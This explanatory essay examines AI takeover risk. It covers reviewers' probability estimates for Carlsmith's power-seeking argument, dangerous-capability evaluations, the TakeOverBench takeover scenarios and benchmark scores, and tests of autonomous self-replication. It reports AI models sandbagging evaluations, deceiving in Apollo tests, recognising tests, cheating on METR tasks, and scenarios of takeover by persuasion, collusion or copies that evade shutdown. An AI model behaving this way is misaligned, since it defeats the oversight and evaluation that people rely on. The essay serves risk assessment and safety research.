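| Reviewer | Feasibility | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Total |
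|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | 90% | 95% | 95% | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
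| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | unclear | none given | over 80% | far below 1% | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

Soares's total is nearly four million times Thorstad's. Half of the reviewers' totals were 2 percent or lower, and five were above Carlsmith's original 5 percent.

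A reviewer's estimate for disempowerment is a poor guide to their overall estimate. Wallace and the software engineer both thought disempowerment much more likely than Carlsmith did, given the earlier premises, yet both reached an overall estimate of 2 percent. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build the systems by 2070. If he learned that they had arrived and kept his other estimates the same, his overall estimate would rise from about 2 to 17 percent. The engineer expected smaller failures to alert people in time to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. Garfinkel's estimate for disempowerment is close to Carlsmith's, but his overall estimate is low, mainly because he doubted the timing and thought it might be easy in practice to select for AI systems that do not seek power.

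Aschenbrenner disputed the capability question directly. He thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily, with help from other AI systems, competition between many actors, better cybersecurity and control over computing power. He compared a misaligned AI to China, which he described as a powerful agent with bad aims that competition keeps in check. The comparison assumes that no AI would get much further ahead of its rivals than a large country does, which Bostrom and Soares deny. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expected AI to arrive much sooner and saw many ways the world might get no useful warning.

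### Whether six steps make the answer too small

Soares objected to the method as well as to the numbers. He argued that people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to choose probabilities near the middle, so the number of steps largely determines the answer. If each step has a probability of one half, three steps give 12.5 percent and six give about 1.6 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected this effect, which he called the multi-stage fallacy.

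He thinks the effect is strongest in the later steps, because people find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have really happened. If AI systems have already sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage, testing, regulation and caution have all failed. Whatever made them fail would probably weaken the response too, so the chance of disempowerment in that world should be well above the average person's first guess. Carlsmith partly agreed, and wrote that he had been thinking about revising this premise because the two outcomes seemed more closely linked than his number implied.

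Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about how people would respond to a warning. Soares thinks few AI systems would be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone, so such warnings would be rare. He predicts that governments would waste any they got, citing their response to COVID-19. Carlsmith replied that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller disasters and still provoked strong reactions. These examples don't settle how governments would treat a technology that was making companies enormous amounts of money.

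Carlsmith had tried to guard against the problem by including a version with only three premises. He put 65 percent on feasibility, 35 percent on alignment difficulty and 20 percent on disempowerment amounting to an existential catastrophe, which multiply to 4.6 percent. He also restated the argument as a list of ways things could go well. Soares said the restatement does not help, because in it humanity survives if *any* step fails, so middling guesses push up the chance of survival. He suggested instead listing what survival requires, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which he said were not his own numbers, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent.

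Carlsmith answered that humanity does not strictly need all three of those things. It might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance. He also argued that some claims do require many things to go a certain way. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should get a tiny probability, and merging the steps would only hide how much has to happen. He thought the skill lay in dividing an argument where its real uncertainties are.

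The number of steps seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares got 77 percent from the three-premise version and 69 percent from the six-premise one, while Carlsmith got about 5 percent from both. This is a weak test, since Carlsmith deliberately kept his versions consistent, but the difference between the two men's estimates is far larger than the difference between either man's versions. Most of the disagreement comes from their beliefs about AI and governments.

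Other reviewers give the objection more support. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44 percent, but he gave 65 percent as his total. Garfinkel's came to only 0.4 percent, which surprised him because he would have guessed a couple of percent. He thought the many steps might have biased him downwards. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the questions to 21 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, and added a question about the fallacy.

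### Whether useful power is power an AI would seek

Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks the larger mistake is in the premises. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the alignment difficulty and damage premises both rely on instrumental convergence, and that Carlsmith and others have not established a strong enough form of it. It is easy to show that power would help an agent reach its goals. It is much harder to show that the agent would therefore seek power, and harder still to show that it would seek so much that humanity permanently lost control.

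Carlsmith gives the example of robbing a bank. He could use the money, but he wouldn't do it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. Likewise, an AI might have goals that power would help it achieve, but care too much about the consequences to disempower everyone. He accepts that some misalignment is almost certain, but it could be as minor as valuing green tea slightly too highly. The argument requires systems so badly misaligned that they would be willing to disempower humanity to achieve their goals.

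The usual evidence for misalignment comes from training that goes wrong. For example, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and when there were plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that no known case comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs, and that many of the cases depend on very simple systems. Language models understand human instructions much better than those systems do. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

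That exchange shows that the model can give the right answer, but a system's statement about what it would do is weak evidence of what it does when it has the tools and a task to finish. Thorstad's point about the missing examples is stronger. He also argues that mathematical theorems about power-seeking, especially those of Alexander Turner and colleagues, do not establish the claim Carlsmith needs. These objections remove a reason for confidence that AI systems would seek power on that scale, but they don't show that the systems wouldn't, and they fall far short of supporting the 0.1 percent that Thorstad gave for alignment difficulty in his review.

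Carlsmith has since called his discussion of instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of the paper. He still thinks that most people seek power when it is easy enough to get. Most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, though few devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company. Whether an AI would try to take power therefore depends on the combination of its aims, abilities and circumstances. He says there is no clean argument that an AI would try to take over if it could not do so very easily, only a collection of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier.

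On this reply, capability matters more than the six-step calculation suggests. If takeover became easier, a misaligned system would have more reason to attempt it and would be more likely to succeed. Suppose new evidence about capabilities raised the probability of the disempowerment premise from 40 to 80 percent. The total would be 10.3 percent if nothing else changed, but 15.8 percent if the evidence also raised alignment difficulty from 40 to 50 percent and damage from 65 to 80 percent. Soares's warning about steps that rise and fall together also applies here.

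### How much of the argument current systems settle

Today's AI agents do agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense. METR's time-horizon tests show them breaking long software tasks into steps, carrying out those steps and changing course when something fails. The agents also have at least some strategic awareness. Current models can answer Carlsmith's questions about computing power and shutdown. In the experiments where models did worse on tests after learning that high scores would restrict their deployment, they appear to have acted on a prediction of how people would respond to their scores. It is less clear how often such predictions affect their ordinary work.

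Advanced capability is harder to judge. AI systems now outperform leading experts on some research and engineering problems, but Carlsmith's definition requires almost complete automation of the tasks, and people still direct and check much of this work. Readers will say that current systems qualify if they take the task to be solving a hard problem, but may not if they take it to be running a whole research programme. The incentives premise looks close to settled, since companies are spending heavily to build and sell agents. Carlsmith's main doubt about it was that specialised tools without these properties might be able to perform most of the tasks.

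If the feasibility and incentives premises are both true, Carlsmith's remaining probabilities multiply to 9.9 percent. But he chose them for a deadline of 2070, and they would probably change if such systems arrived early. Soares, for example, said he would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI came after 2070, when people would have had longer to prepare.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as narrower claims, some of which researchers can test, such as whether AI systems know that they are AI systems and can tell whether they are in training or in use. Such tests can inform the alignment difficulty premise. The damage and disempowerment premises still rest on judgement, because no AI has done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power and nobody has seen how governments would respond. The catastrophe premise is partly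 a question of values. Aschenbrenner put its probability at only 50 percent, because he thought the AI systems that took over might have values similar to or better than human ones.

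## The nine dangerous capabilities of 2023 and the attempt to score them

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities and urged AI companies to test their models for them. This gave developers something to check before releasing a particular model, which Carlsmith's premises did not. The paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center, two policy institutes and several universities. They included Bengio and two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Kokotajlo and Garfinkel. Kokotajlo had put the overall risk at 65 percent and Garfinkel at 0.4 percent, so people could evidently agree on what to test while disagreeing about how likely a catastrophe was.

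| Capability | What a model with it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems without getting caught |
| Deception | Make people believe false things, and keep track of what it has to hide |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs and get them to do things they otherwise would not |
| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use political influence where many actors compete |
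| Weapons acquisition | Get access to existing weapons or help to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them to obstacles and opponents |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or make the people who build risky ones much more productive |
| Situational awareness | Know that it is a model, and whether it is in training, in testing or in use |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its surroundings, earn money and pay for computers to run more AI systems |

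All six of Bostrom's superpowers have a rough counterpart among the nine capabilities, although economic productivity is covered only by the money-making part of self-proliferation. But Bostrom measured each skill against the rest of civilisation, whereas Shevlane and colleagues set no level for any of the nine. For example, they describe a model that is "effective" at shaping beliefs, but leave testers to decide how effective it must be to count as dangerous.

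The researchers mostly chose capabilities that help somebody exert influence or threaten security, plus a few, such as situational awareness, that would help a misaligned AI evade human oversight. They did not work backwards from one takeover story. They left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, though those could matter too. The list reflects their informed judgement, and they call it non-exhaustive. They thank the participants in an online discussion and a one-day workshop in February 2023.

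"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines an extreme risk at a threshold far below extinction. The definition covers damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as well as severe disruption such as a war between states or the widespread disempowerment of governments and the public. A disaster that killed 50,000 people would kill about one person in 160,000, so a model could pose an extreme risk by this definition without coming close to threatening humanity's survival.

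A model doesn't need all nine capabilities to be dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest cases to combine several of them, and point out that a user, a hired worker or another AI system could supply one that the model lacks. A model's failure on a test of one capability is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a model that can't persuade anyone is still a problem if the person using it can.

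### Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

Shevlane and colleagues want developers to run two kinds of evaluation. Capability evaluations test whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations test whether it tends to use its capabilities harmfully. Alignment evaluations would check whether a model pursues long-term goals of its own, seeks power, resists shutdown or can be drawn into colluding with other AI systems against people, and whether it refuses when malicious users ask for help.

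A rule of thumb connects the two kinds of test. Developers should assume the worst about a model's motives or its users, and ask whether its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm. If so, they should treat it as highly dangerous, and release it only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it will behave as intended. In *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, a summary for general readers, Shevlane (2023) calls this an unusually high standard of safety. Developers would need less evidence about the motives of a model that could not do much harm even if it tried.

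That order is sensible because evidence about motives is harder to get. A model may say it does not mind being shut down, but this reveals little about what it would do if given a convincing chance to prevent it. Capability tests also have problems. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps made it significantly better at some tasks, so earlier tests would have underestimated it. Shevlane and colleagues also worry that a model could recognise a test and deliberately behave well, and that developers could train models to pass, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests.

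"Model evaluation for extreme risks" excludes "structural" risks, which depend mainly on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces. Passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions one at a time, is largely a structural risk.

Some testing had already begun. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Google DeepMind followed with tests of its own models, and *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the company's first Gemini models, gives some results:

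- **Cyber-offence.** The testers set the models security puzzles and let them run commands on a computer. The strongest models solved various entry-level puzzles, but every model struggled when a puzzle required longer exploration and planning.
- **Persuasion and deception.** The models talked one-on-one with human participants. They sometimes managed to deceive or influence people, but the overall results were mixed.
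- **Self-proliferation.** The testers gave AI agents difficult tasks related to acquiring resources and improving themselves. The agents were not close to succeeding at most of them.

The testers also thought the models unlikely to provide information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that would lead to catastrophic harm. Those models are long out of date, so the results don't measure today's risk. The methods are less dated, especially the use of real people to test persuasion and deception, which later attempts to score the list left out.

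### Four takeover scenarios

Shevlane and colleagues left others to work out which combinations of capabilities would be most dangerous. Two campaigning organisations took this up in January 2026 with a website, TakeOverBench, which tracks AI progress on the list. PauseAI advocates a temporary pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the Existential Risk Observatory tries to reduce existential risk by informing public debate. Both want people to take the possibility of a takeover seriously, which is a reason to check how they arrived at their numbers, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

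The makers wrote four scenarios and linked each to the capabilities it would require. On the front page of TakeOverBench, they are:

- AI takes over using weapons of mass destruction, which requires seven capabilities, including situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence and self-proliferation
- AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation, which requires six, including the same four
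- AI takes over by improving itself, which requires only AI development
- AI systems in powerful positions take over by colluding, which requires long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy

TakeOverBench's makers claim, in *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* and on the pages for other scenarios, that takeovers like these become possible once AI systems have the listed capabilities, though they do not claim to know how a takeover would unfold. The claim goes well beyond the 2023 paper, in which Shevlane and colleagues listed capabilities to test for. TakeOverBench treats parts of that list as sufficient for a takeover to be possible.

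The word "possible" could just mean that nobody could rule out a takeover any more, which is a modest claim. If it means that the AI systems would succeed if they tried, the scenarios also have to cover access and how people would respond, which a list of skills can't do. Neither meaning covers whether the systems would try. Shevlane and colleagues required misuse or misalignment as well as capability, but TakeOverBench has no scores for alignment.

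The self-improvement scenario depends the most on a single capability. *AI takes over by self-improving* cites Bostrom, who thought that an AI with strong AI research skills could build whatever other skills it lacked. That might justify listing only AI development, provided the AI is good enough at it to set off rapid self-improvement. But TakeOverBench uses Shevlane and colleagues' description of the capability, which includes an assistant that significantly improves the productivity of people building AI with both harmless and harmful uses. The coding agents that AI companies already use probably meet that part of the description. Nobody would conclude from this alone that a takeover is now possible, so the scenario must require much more skill at AI development than the description implies.

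The four scenarios also have no capability in common. Situational awareness and long-horizon planning appear in three of them, but not in the self-improvement scenario. So even if the listed requirements are right, a test showing that AI systems cannot plan would still leave the self-improvement scenario possible.

### What the tests measure

To score the capabilities, the makers reviewed dozens of public benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, and chose those they thought most rigorous and relevant. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page listed these best scores in about April 2026. The last column shows the number of months since they were last updated.

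| Capability | Benchmark | Best score | Model | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |
| Chemical weapons development | ChemBench | 66% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |
| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% | Gemini 3 Pro, in a system called PiEvolve | 4 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | MakeMeSay | 60% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 |
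| Cyber-offence | CyBench | 55% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 |
| Biological weapons development | Virology Capability Test | 48% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | GPT-5, with a crowd forecast | 7 |
| Long-horizon planning | METR's time horizon | 12% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |

There are nine tests for the nine capabilities, but weapons acquisition has two, one for chemical and one for biological weapons, and deception has none. The front page also leaves deception out of its version of Shevlane and colleagues' list, although the site's methods page still refers to nine capabilities. This is an odd gap for a site about takeovers, since an AI that could not hide its intentions would have trouble carrying out most of the scenarios.

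Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, put GPT-5 through 26 evaluations meant to elicit deception, and OpenAI published the results in its safety report on the model. GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4 percent of attempts, compared with 8 percent for OpenAI's earlier o3. These rates vary a lot with the instructions. In one scenario that pressured the model to report false results, it acted covertly 3.4 percent of the time when it had an ordinary goal and 20.7 percent of the time when its instructions described the goal as its only measure of success.

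The makers would have had trouble putting such a number next to the others because it mostly reflects how inclined a model is to lie, and a model that rarely lies may still lie very well. Scoring the ability to lie would require a test more like DeepMind's conversations with people, in which testers could see whether anyone believed the lie.

ForecastBench tests political strategy only indirectly, by measuring how well models predict future events. Shevlane and colleagues suggested success in forecasting competitions on world affairs as a sign of political skill, but forecasting an election is different from winning one. A politician has to build alliances, decide when to keep or break promises, and respond to rivals who are doing the same, and forecasting questions don't test these skills. The best score also came from a version of GPT-5 that was given a crowd's forecast, so it partly reflects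 the crowd's judgement.

The test for persuasion is a word game. Shevlane and colleagues described an early form of it, in which a model had to lead an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. *MakeMeSay*, the documentation for a public copy of OpenAI's test, describes a version in which a second AI system plays the person. The model has up to 30 turns of conversation to get the other system to say a codeword without arousing suspicion. Steering a conversation unnoticed is probably part of manipulation, but the game does not require the model to change anyone's mind or get them to do something they would regret.

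*Persuasion & manipulation*, the page explaining the choice, acknowledges that persuading a model may be quite different from persuading a human. The makers chose the game mainly because OpenAI had adopted it. Studies with human participants often did not compare several models, and rankings based on head-to-head contests were hard to interpret. These are fair reasons for using the game as a stopgap, and the makers ask researchers to run regular controlled tests on people. Until someone does, a score of 60 percent is weak evidence of how many voters or employees an AI could persuade.

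Even a closely related test can give a misleading impression of how developed a capability is. OpenAI's report groups several tests under AI self-improvement. GPT-5 solved about 75 percent of the problems in one of them, in which models fix known faults in existing software. It solved 2 percent in another, a set of 20 research and engineering problems that had each held up a major OpenAI project for at least a day. A site scoring AI development would have shown the capability as three-quarters complete or barely started, depending on which of these tests it used.

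The scores are also hard to compare with each other. For most of the tests, the score is the percentage of questions the model answered correctly, so it depends on how difficult the questions are. On the Virology Capability Test, the best score was 48 percent, more than double the 22.6 percent that OpenAI's report gives as the average for human experts answering questions chosen to suit their own expertise. A reader couldn't tell this from the table, and might think the AI was closer to human level at persuasion, where it scored 60 percent.

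The highest score, for situational awareness, casts some doubt on the others, because a model that can tell when it is being tested could choose to do badly. METR found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach accordingly. In one case it identified the exact test environment, though in others it guessed wrong. METR saw no clear evidence that GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose, and thought it unlikely that the model could have done so strategically without being noticed. However, deliberate underperformance becomes harder to rule out as models gain situational awareness.

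### How old the scores are

Three of the nine scores had not changed for 13 months. METR's original time-horizon paper, from early 2025, gives an idea of how much this might matter. It reported that horizons had been doubling about every seven months over the longer term, and about every four months more recently. At those rates, horizons would grow about 3.6 times (2^(13/7)) to 9.5 times (2^(13/4)) in 13 months. Skill at persuasion may not grow at the same rate as skill at software tasks, but a score from early 2025 is poor evidence about the models of 2026.

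The best reported score may also be lower than the best that existing models could get. Six of the nine records belonged to Claude models. When a reader asked why, one of the makers said the data came from public leaderboards and from the reports companies publish with new models, and that Anthropic published more of these results than others. A strong model does not appear if its developer publishes nothing. To their credit, the makers show the age of each score beside it, and they argue that the delays are a reason to run the tests more often.

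### Is the full mark 8 hours or 40?

Long-horizon planning had the lowest score in the table, and it is also the one that depends most on a choice by the makers. A time horizon is a number of hours and has no natural maximum, so to turn it into a percentage they had to decide how many hours should count as 100 percent:

score = time horizon / hours that count as 100 percent

When the site launched, a horizon of 8 hours earned the full score. Thomas Kwa of METR objected the same day in the comments on Otto Barten's launch announcement, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (2026). He wrote that METR did not consider 8 hours enough autonomy for a takeover and that its working lower bound was 40 hours. The team member who had collected most of the data agreed that 8 hours was somewhat arbitrary. A week after the launch, the site had switched to 40 hours.

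A score of 12 percent on the new scale means a horizon of 0.12 × 40 = 4.8 hours. On the old scale, the same AI would have scored 4.8/8, or 60 percent, for planning. That would have put planning level with persuasion, near the middle of the table instead of at the bottom.

The 40-hour figure is less solid than the threshold for a full mark should be. Kwa traced it to METR's report on GPT-5, but when questioned, he said that "working lower bound" was perhaps too strong and called it an initial guess at a warning threshold for two developments. These were "rogue replication" (AI systems getting and keeping the resources to operate independently of humans) and AI that makes AI researchers ten times as productive. He did not know the exact reasoning behind the number, but he offered one consideration in its support, that people can't really start viable companies with plans that take only about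 a week of work. To do the equivalent with a 40-hour horizon while continuously avoiding detection, an AI would need to have made up for weaknesses such as its poor performance against opponents.

According to OpenAI, METR found that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, which METR considered far from sufficient for either development. In its next report for OpenAI, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR projected that horizons would stay below 20 hours for the next six months if the trend held. It said this was still less than AI systems would need to pose catastrophic risks by either route.

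One of its reasons was that AI agents did worse in messy real-world settings than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Another was that the tenfold speed-up in AI research would require reliable AI. If an engineer needs more than a tenth of the original time to check and correct the AI's code, the work can't go ten times faster even if the AI writes the code instantly. Rogue replication would require reliability too, because the AI would have to evade people looking for it, such as fraud investigators.

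These are good reasons to think that a dangerous horizon is longer than 20 hours, at least on METR's tasks, but they don't justify choosing 40 hours in particular. If a full score had required 30 hours, the planning score would have been 16 percent, and if it had required 80, the score would have been 6 percent. METR's figure was also a guess about when to start worrying about two possible precursors of a takeover, whereas TakeOverBench uses it as the top of the scale.

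The choice of full mark also affects forecasts. A horizon of 4.8 hours has to double about 0.7 times to reach 8 hours, which takes around three months if it doubles every four months and five if it doubles every seven. It has to double about 3.1 times to reach 40 hours, which takes around 12 months at the faster pace and 21 at the slower one. Raising the full mark from 8 hours to 40 thus delays the date when planning reaches 100 percent by about 9 to 16 months. The new score of 12 percent is still easy to misread as a sign of safety, even though three more doublings would bring it to 96 percent.

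The horizon has since become harder to measure. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts in which it cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The lower figure is 28 percent of a 40-hour mark but 141 percent of an 8-hour one. The higher figure is well above both marks, and beyond what METR thinks its test can reliably measure.

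### What the makers say is missing

A reader of the launch announcement asked what the percentages were percentages of, and whether a score of 100 percent meant a takeover. Barten answered "Not really," because nobody knows what level of capability would make a takeover possible. He considered human expert level a relevant boundary. The site marks that level on the charts for individual benchmarks where this makes sense, but not on the front page, because the makers thought it would be too messy there. A casual visitor would have learned more from that mark than from the percentages.

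Barten also reported a quick survey of 15 people who worked in technology but not on existential risk. Almost all of them could correctly say what the site was tracking. That is encouraging, but someone can know that the site tracks progress towards a takeover without knowing whether 60 percent is alarming.

The makers acknowledge the larger gaps. Barten wrote that the threat models behind fears of AI takeover have received little serious academic attention. Even with accurate threat models, nobody would know which levels of capability, or "red lines", would make each scenario feasible. If researchers did agree on red lines, they still would not always know how to tell from a benchmark that a model had crossed one.

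The Existential Risk Observatory has started a project on the threat models with the research group MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology. Barten says the project aims to build a consensus among researchers on existential threats from AI. He wants it to start with threat models, then move to the capabilities each one needs, then red lines, and finally benchmarks. The benchmarks would include new tests where the existing ones, which TakeOverBench was limited to, cannot measure what matters.

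## Autonomous replication as a test case

Self-proliferation, one of the capabilities on Shevlane and colleagues' list, has already been through most of the steps that Barten wants for the others. Researchers usually call it autonomous replication, meaning an AI system's ability to obtain resources, run copies of itself and keep going without human help. Since 2023 they have described the threat and built tests for it, and AI companies have written it into their safety policies. The companies then gave it lower priority while AI systems became much better at the tests.

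### Why copies would matter

If a harmful program runs on a single computer, the owner can stop it by switching the computer off. If a system could pay for other computers and run copies of itself on them, switching off one computer would not stop it. People would have to find every copy or cut off the money that kept the copies running.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave a working definition of this capability, which they call "autonomous replication and adaptation", in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, METR's report on its early agent tests. A system has it to the extent that it can, without human help, earn money, buy computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when something isn't working.

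They deliberately left out the ability to escape from a developer, because somebody might steal or leak a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it. A model that could never have escaped by itself would then be outside anyway, and the important question would be whether it could support itself there. This definition doesn't require the AI to want to be free, because a person could start the process. Google took that view in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024, which classed replication as a risk of misuse.

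Kinniment and colleagues argued mainly that replication would make it much harder for developers to estimate the worst a model could do. Developers can get some idea by testing the model as it is today, but thousands or millions of copies might run for years outside human control, improving themselves and perhaps training more capable successors. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do a lot of damage on that scale. Kinniment and colleagues did not claim that replication would end in catastrophe, but they wrote that its consequences could be "wide-reaching and hard-to-anticipate".

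A population like this would still have to pay its way and avoid getting shut down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month the copies earn enough beyond their own costs to pay for 20 percent more copies, and that investigators and computing companies then remove 10 percent of the total. Each month the population is multiplied by

(1 + 0.20) × (1 − 0.10) = 1.08

and it doubles in about nine months. If the investigators remove 20 percent, the multiplier is 0.96 and the population halves in about 17 months. Fairly small changes in income or enforcement can decide whether it grows or dies out. Income might be hard to sustain, since the copies would be competing for paid work with similar AI systems that companies run legally and that don't have to hide. Google's framework was more pessimistic. Its rationale was that a model able to expand its own capacity could scale up harmful activity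 without running into resource limits, and that the activity might be especially hard to contain if well-equipped malicious groups supported it.

### METR's first tests

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, which are programs that let a language model take an action, see the result and choose the next action. Three used versions of GPT-4 and one used Anthropic's Claude. Each agent tried 12 tasks, ranging from looking something up to engineering jobs the researchers considered nearly as hard as replication. Human overseers intercepted actions that could have affected outsiders. They also overrode the models' refusals, because the goal was to measure what the agents could do rather than what they were inclined to do.

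The researchers were fairly confident that any system capable of replicating in the real world could do most or all of the 12 tasks. The tasks therefore worked as a list of necessary conditions, and failing them was evidence that an agent could not replicate. For most tasks, the researchers supplied the accounts an agent would need, because agents often failed to create their own and that one weakness could have hidden their other abilities.

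Nine of the 48 attempts succeeded completely, all on the four easiest of the 12 tasks. The agents often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but then repeated commands that had already failed, misdiagnosed errors or made up results. Sometimes they failed by shutting down their own program.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of replication. They would not extend this conclusion to the next generation of models, which they took to mean models with roughly 100 times as much effective computing power, unless developers also ran tests partway through training. Changes that take less computing power might matter too. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an early version, although OpenAI's additional training was meant to make it more helpful and less harmful, not better at replication.

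### RepliBench and the rise in scores

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, later built a larger set of tests called RepliBench. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. They cover four areas: getting a model's weights, getting computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the copies running. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60 percent.

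That is a large improvement, but the score is an average over separate tasks, and a real system would have to complete the stages one after another. A 60 percent score therefore doesn't mean a 60 percent chance of replicating. The models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones. A hypothetical model that succeeds 90, 90, 40 and 20 percent of the time at four stages would average 60 percent, but if the stages are independent, its chance of completing all four in a row would be about 6.5 percent. A model that scored 60 percent at every stage would have the same average but about a 13 percent chance of completing all four.

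The UK AI Security Institute largely accepts that such tests are artificial. Its tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and nobody is trying to find the agent while it works. The institute judged that the models it had tested by late 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to do so spontaneously. The institute had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts.

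Artificial tests can also make models look weaker than they are. The institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do, and Kinniment and colleagues warned that better supporting software could improve an agent without any change to the model. It is therefore hard to tell whether the scores are too high or too low. This mattered much less in 2023, when agents were failing tasks that were easier than replicating in the real world.

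The 60 percent figure is also more than a year old. METR's time-horizon estimates rose about fivefold from GPT-5 in summer 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, even with cheating counted as failure. An agent that can complete much longer software tasks would very probably do better on RepliBench too, at least on the parts that are mostly software engineering. It is harder to say how much better it would be at keeping copies running while people tried to remove them, which METR's time-horizon tasks do not measure.

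### How the companies' priorities changed

Anthropic was the first of the three big developers to give replication a formal role. Its first safety policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that showed various precursors of autonomous replication. People outside the company had trouble working out exactly where the threshold was. Commenters on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued over whether five tasks that Anthropic used as an early warning represented the threshold itself. One concluded that the company had not clearly changed its policy, but had either chosen a poor warning test or come to think the tasks were unusually easy without saying so.

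In October 2024 Anthropic openly demoted replication in a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, turning the threshold into a "checkpoint" that a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and now believed that replication abilities at the level it first considered did not call for the stronger standard.

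A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* found the change unsettling and complained that the company had not explained it. The complaint is slightly unfair, because the policy's changelog does give a reason, but that reason amounts to a change of mind, and the changelog doesn't include the analysis behind it. The commenter also asked why the company would need more flexibility instead of less when it had presumably learned more about the risk over the year.

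The same revision added a threshold for automating AI research. A model would reach it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it sped up progress so much that one year brought advances that had previously taken two. Anthropic added the threshold because such a model could bring rapid and unpredictable advances, perhaps faster than anyone could evaluate them, and might give early warning of automated research in other fields. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) mentioned replication in its discussion of thresholds as an example of other capabilities that "may warrant similar attention".

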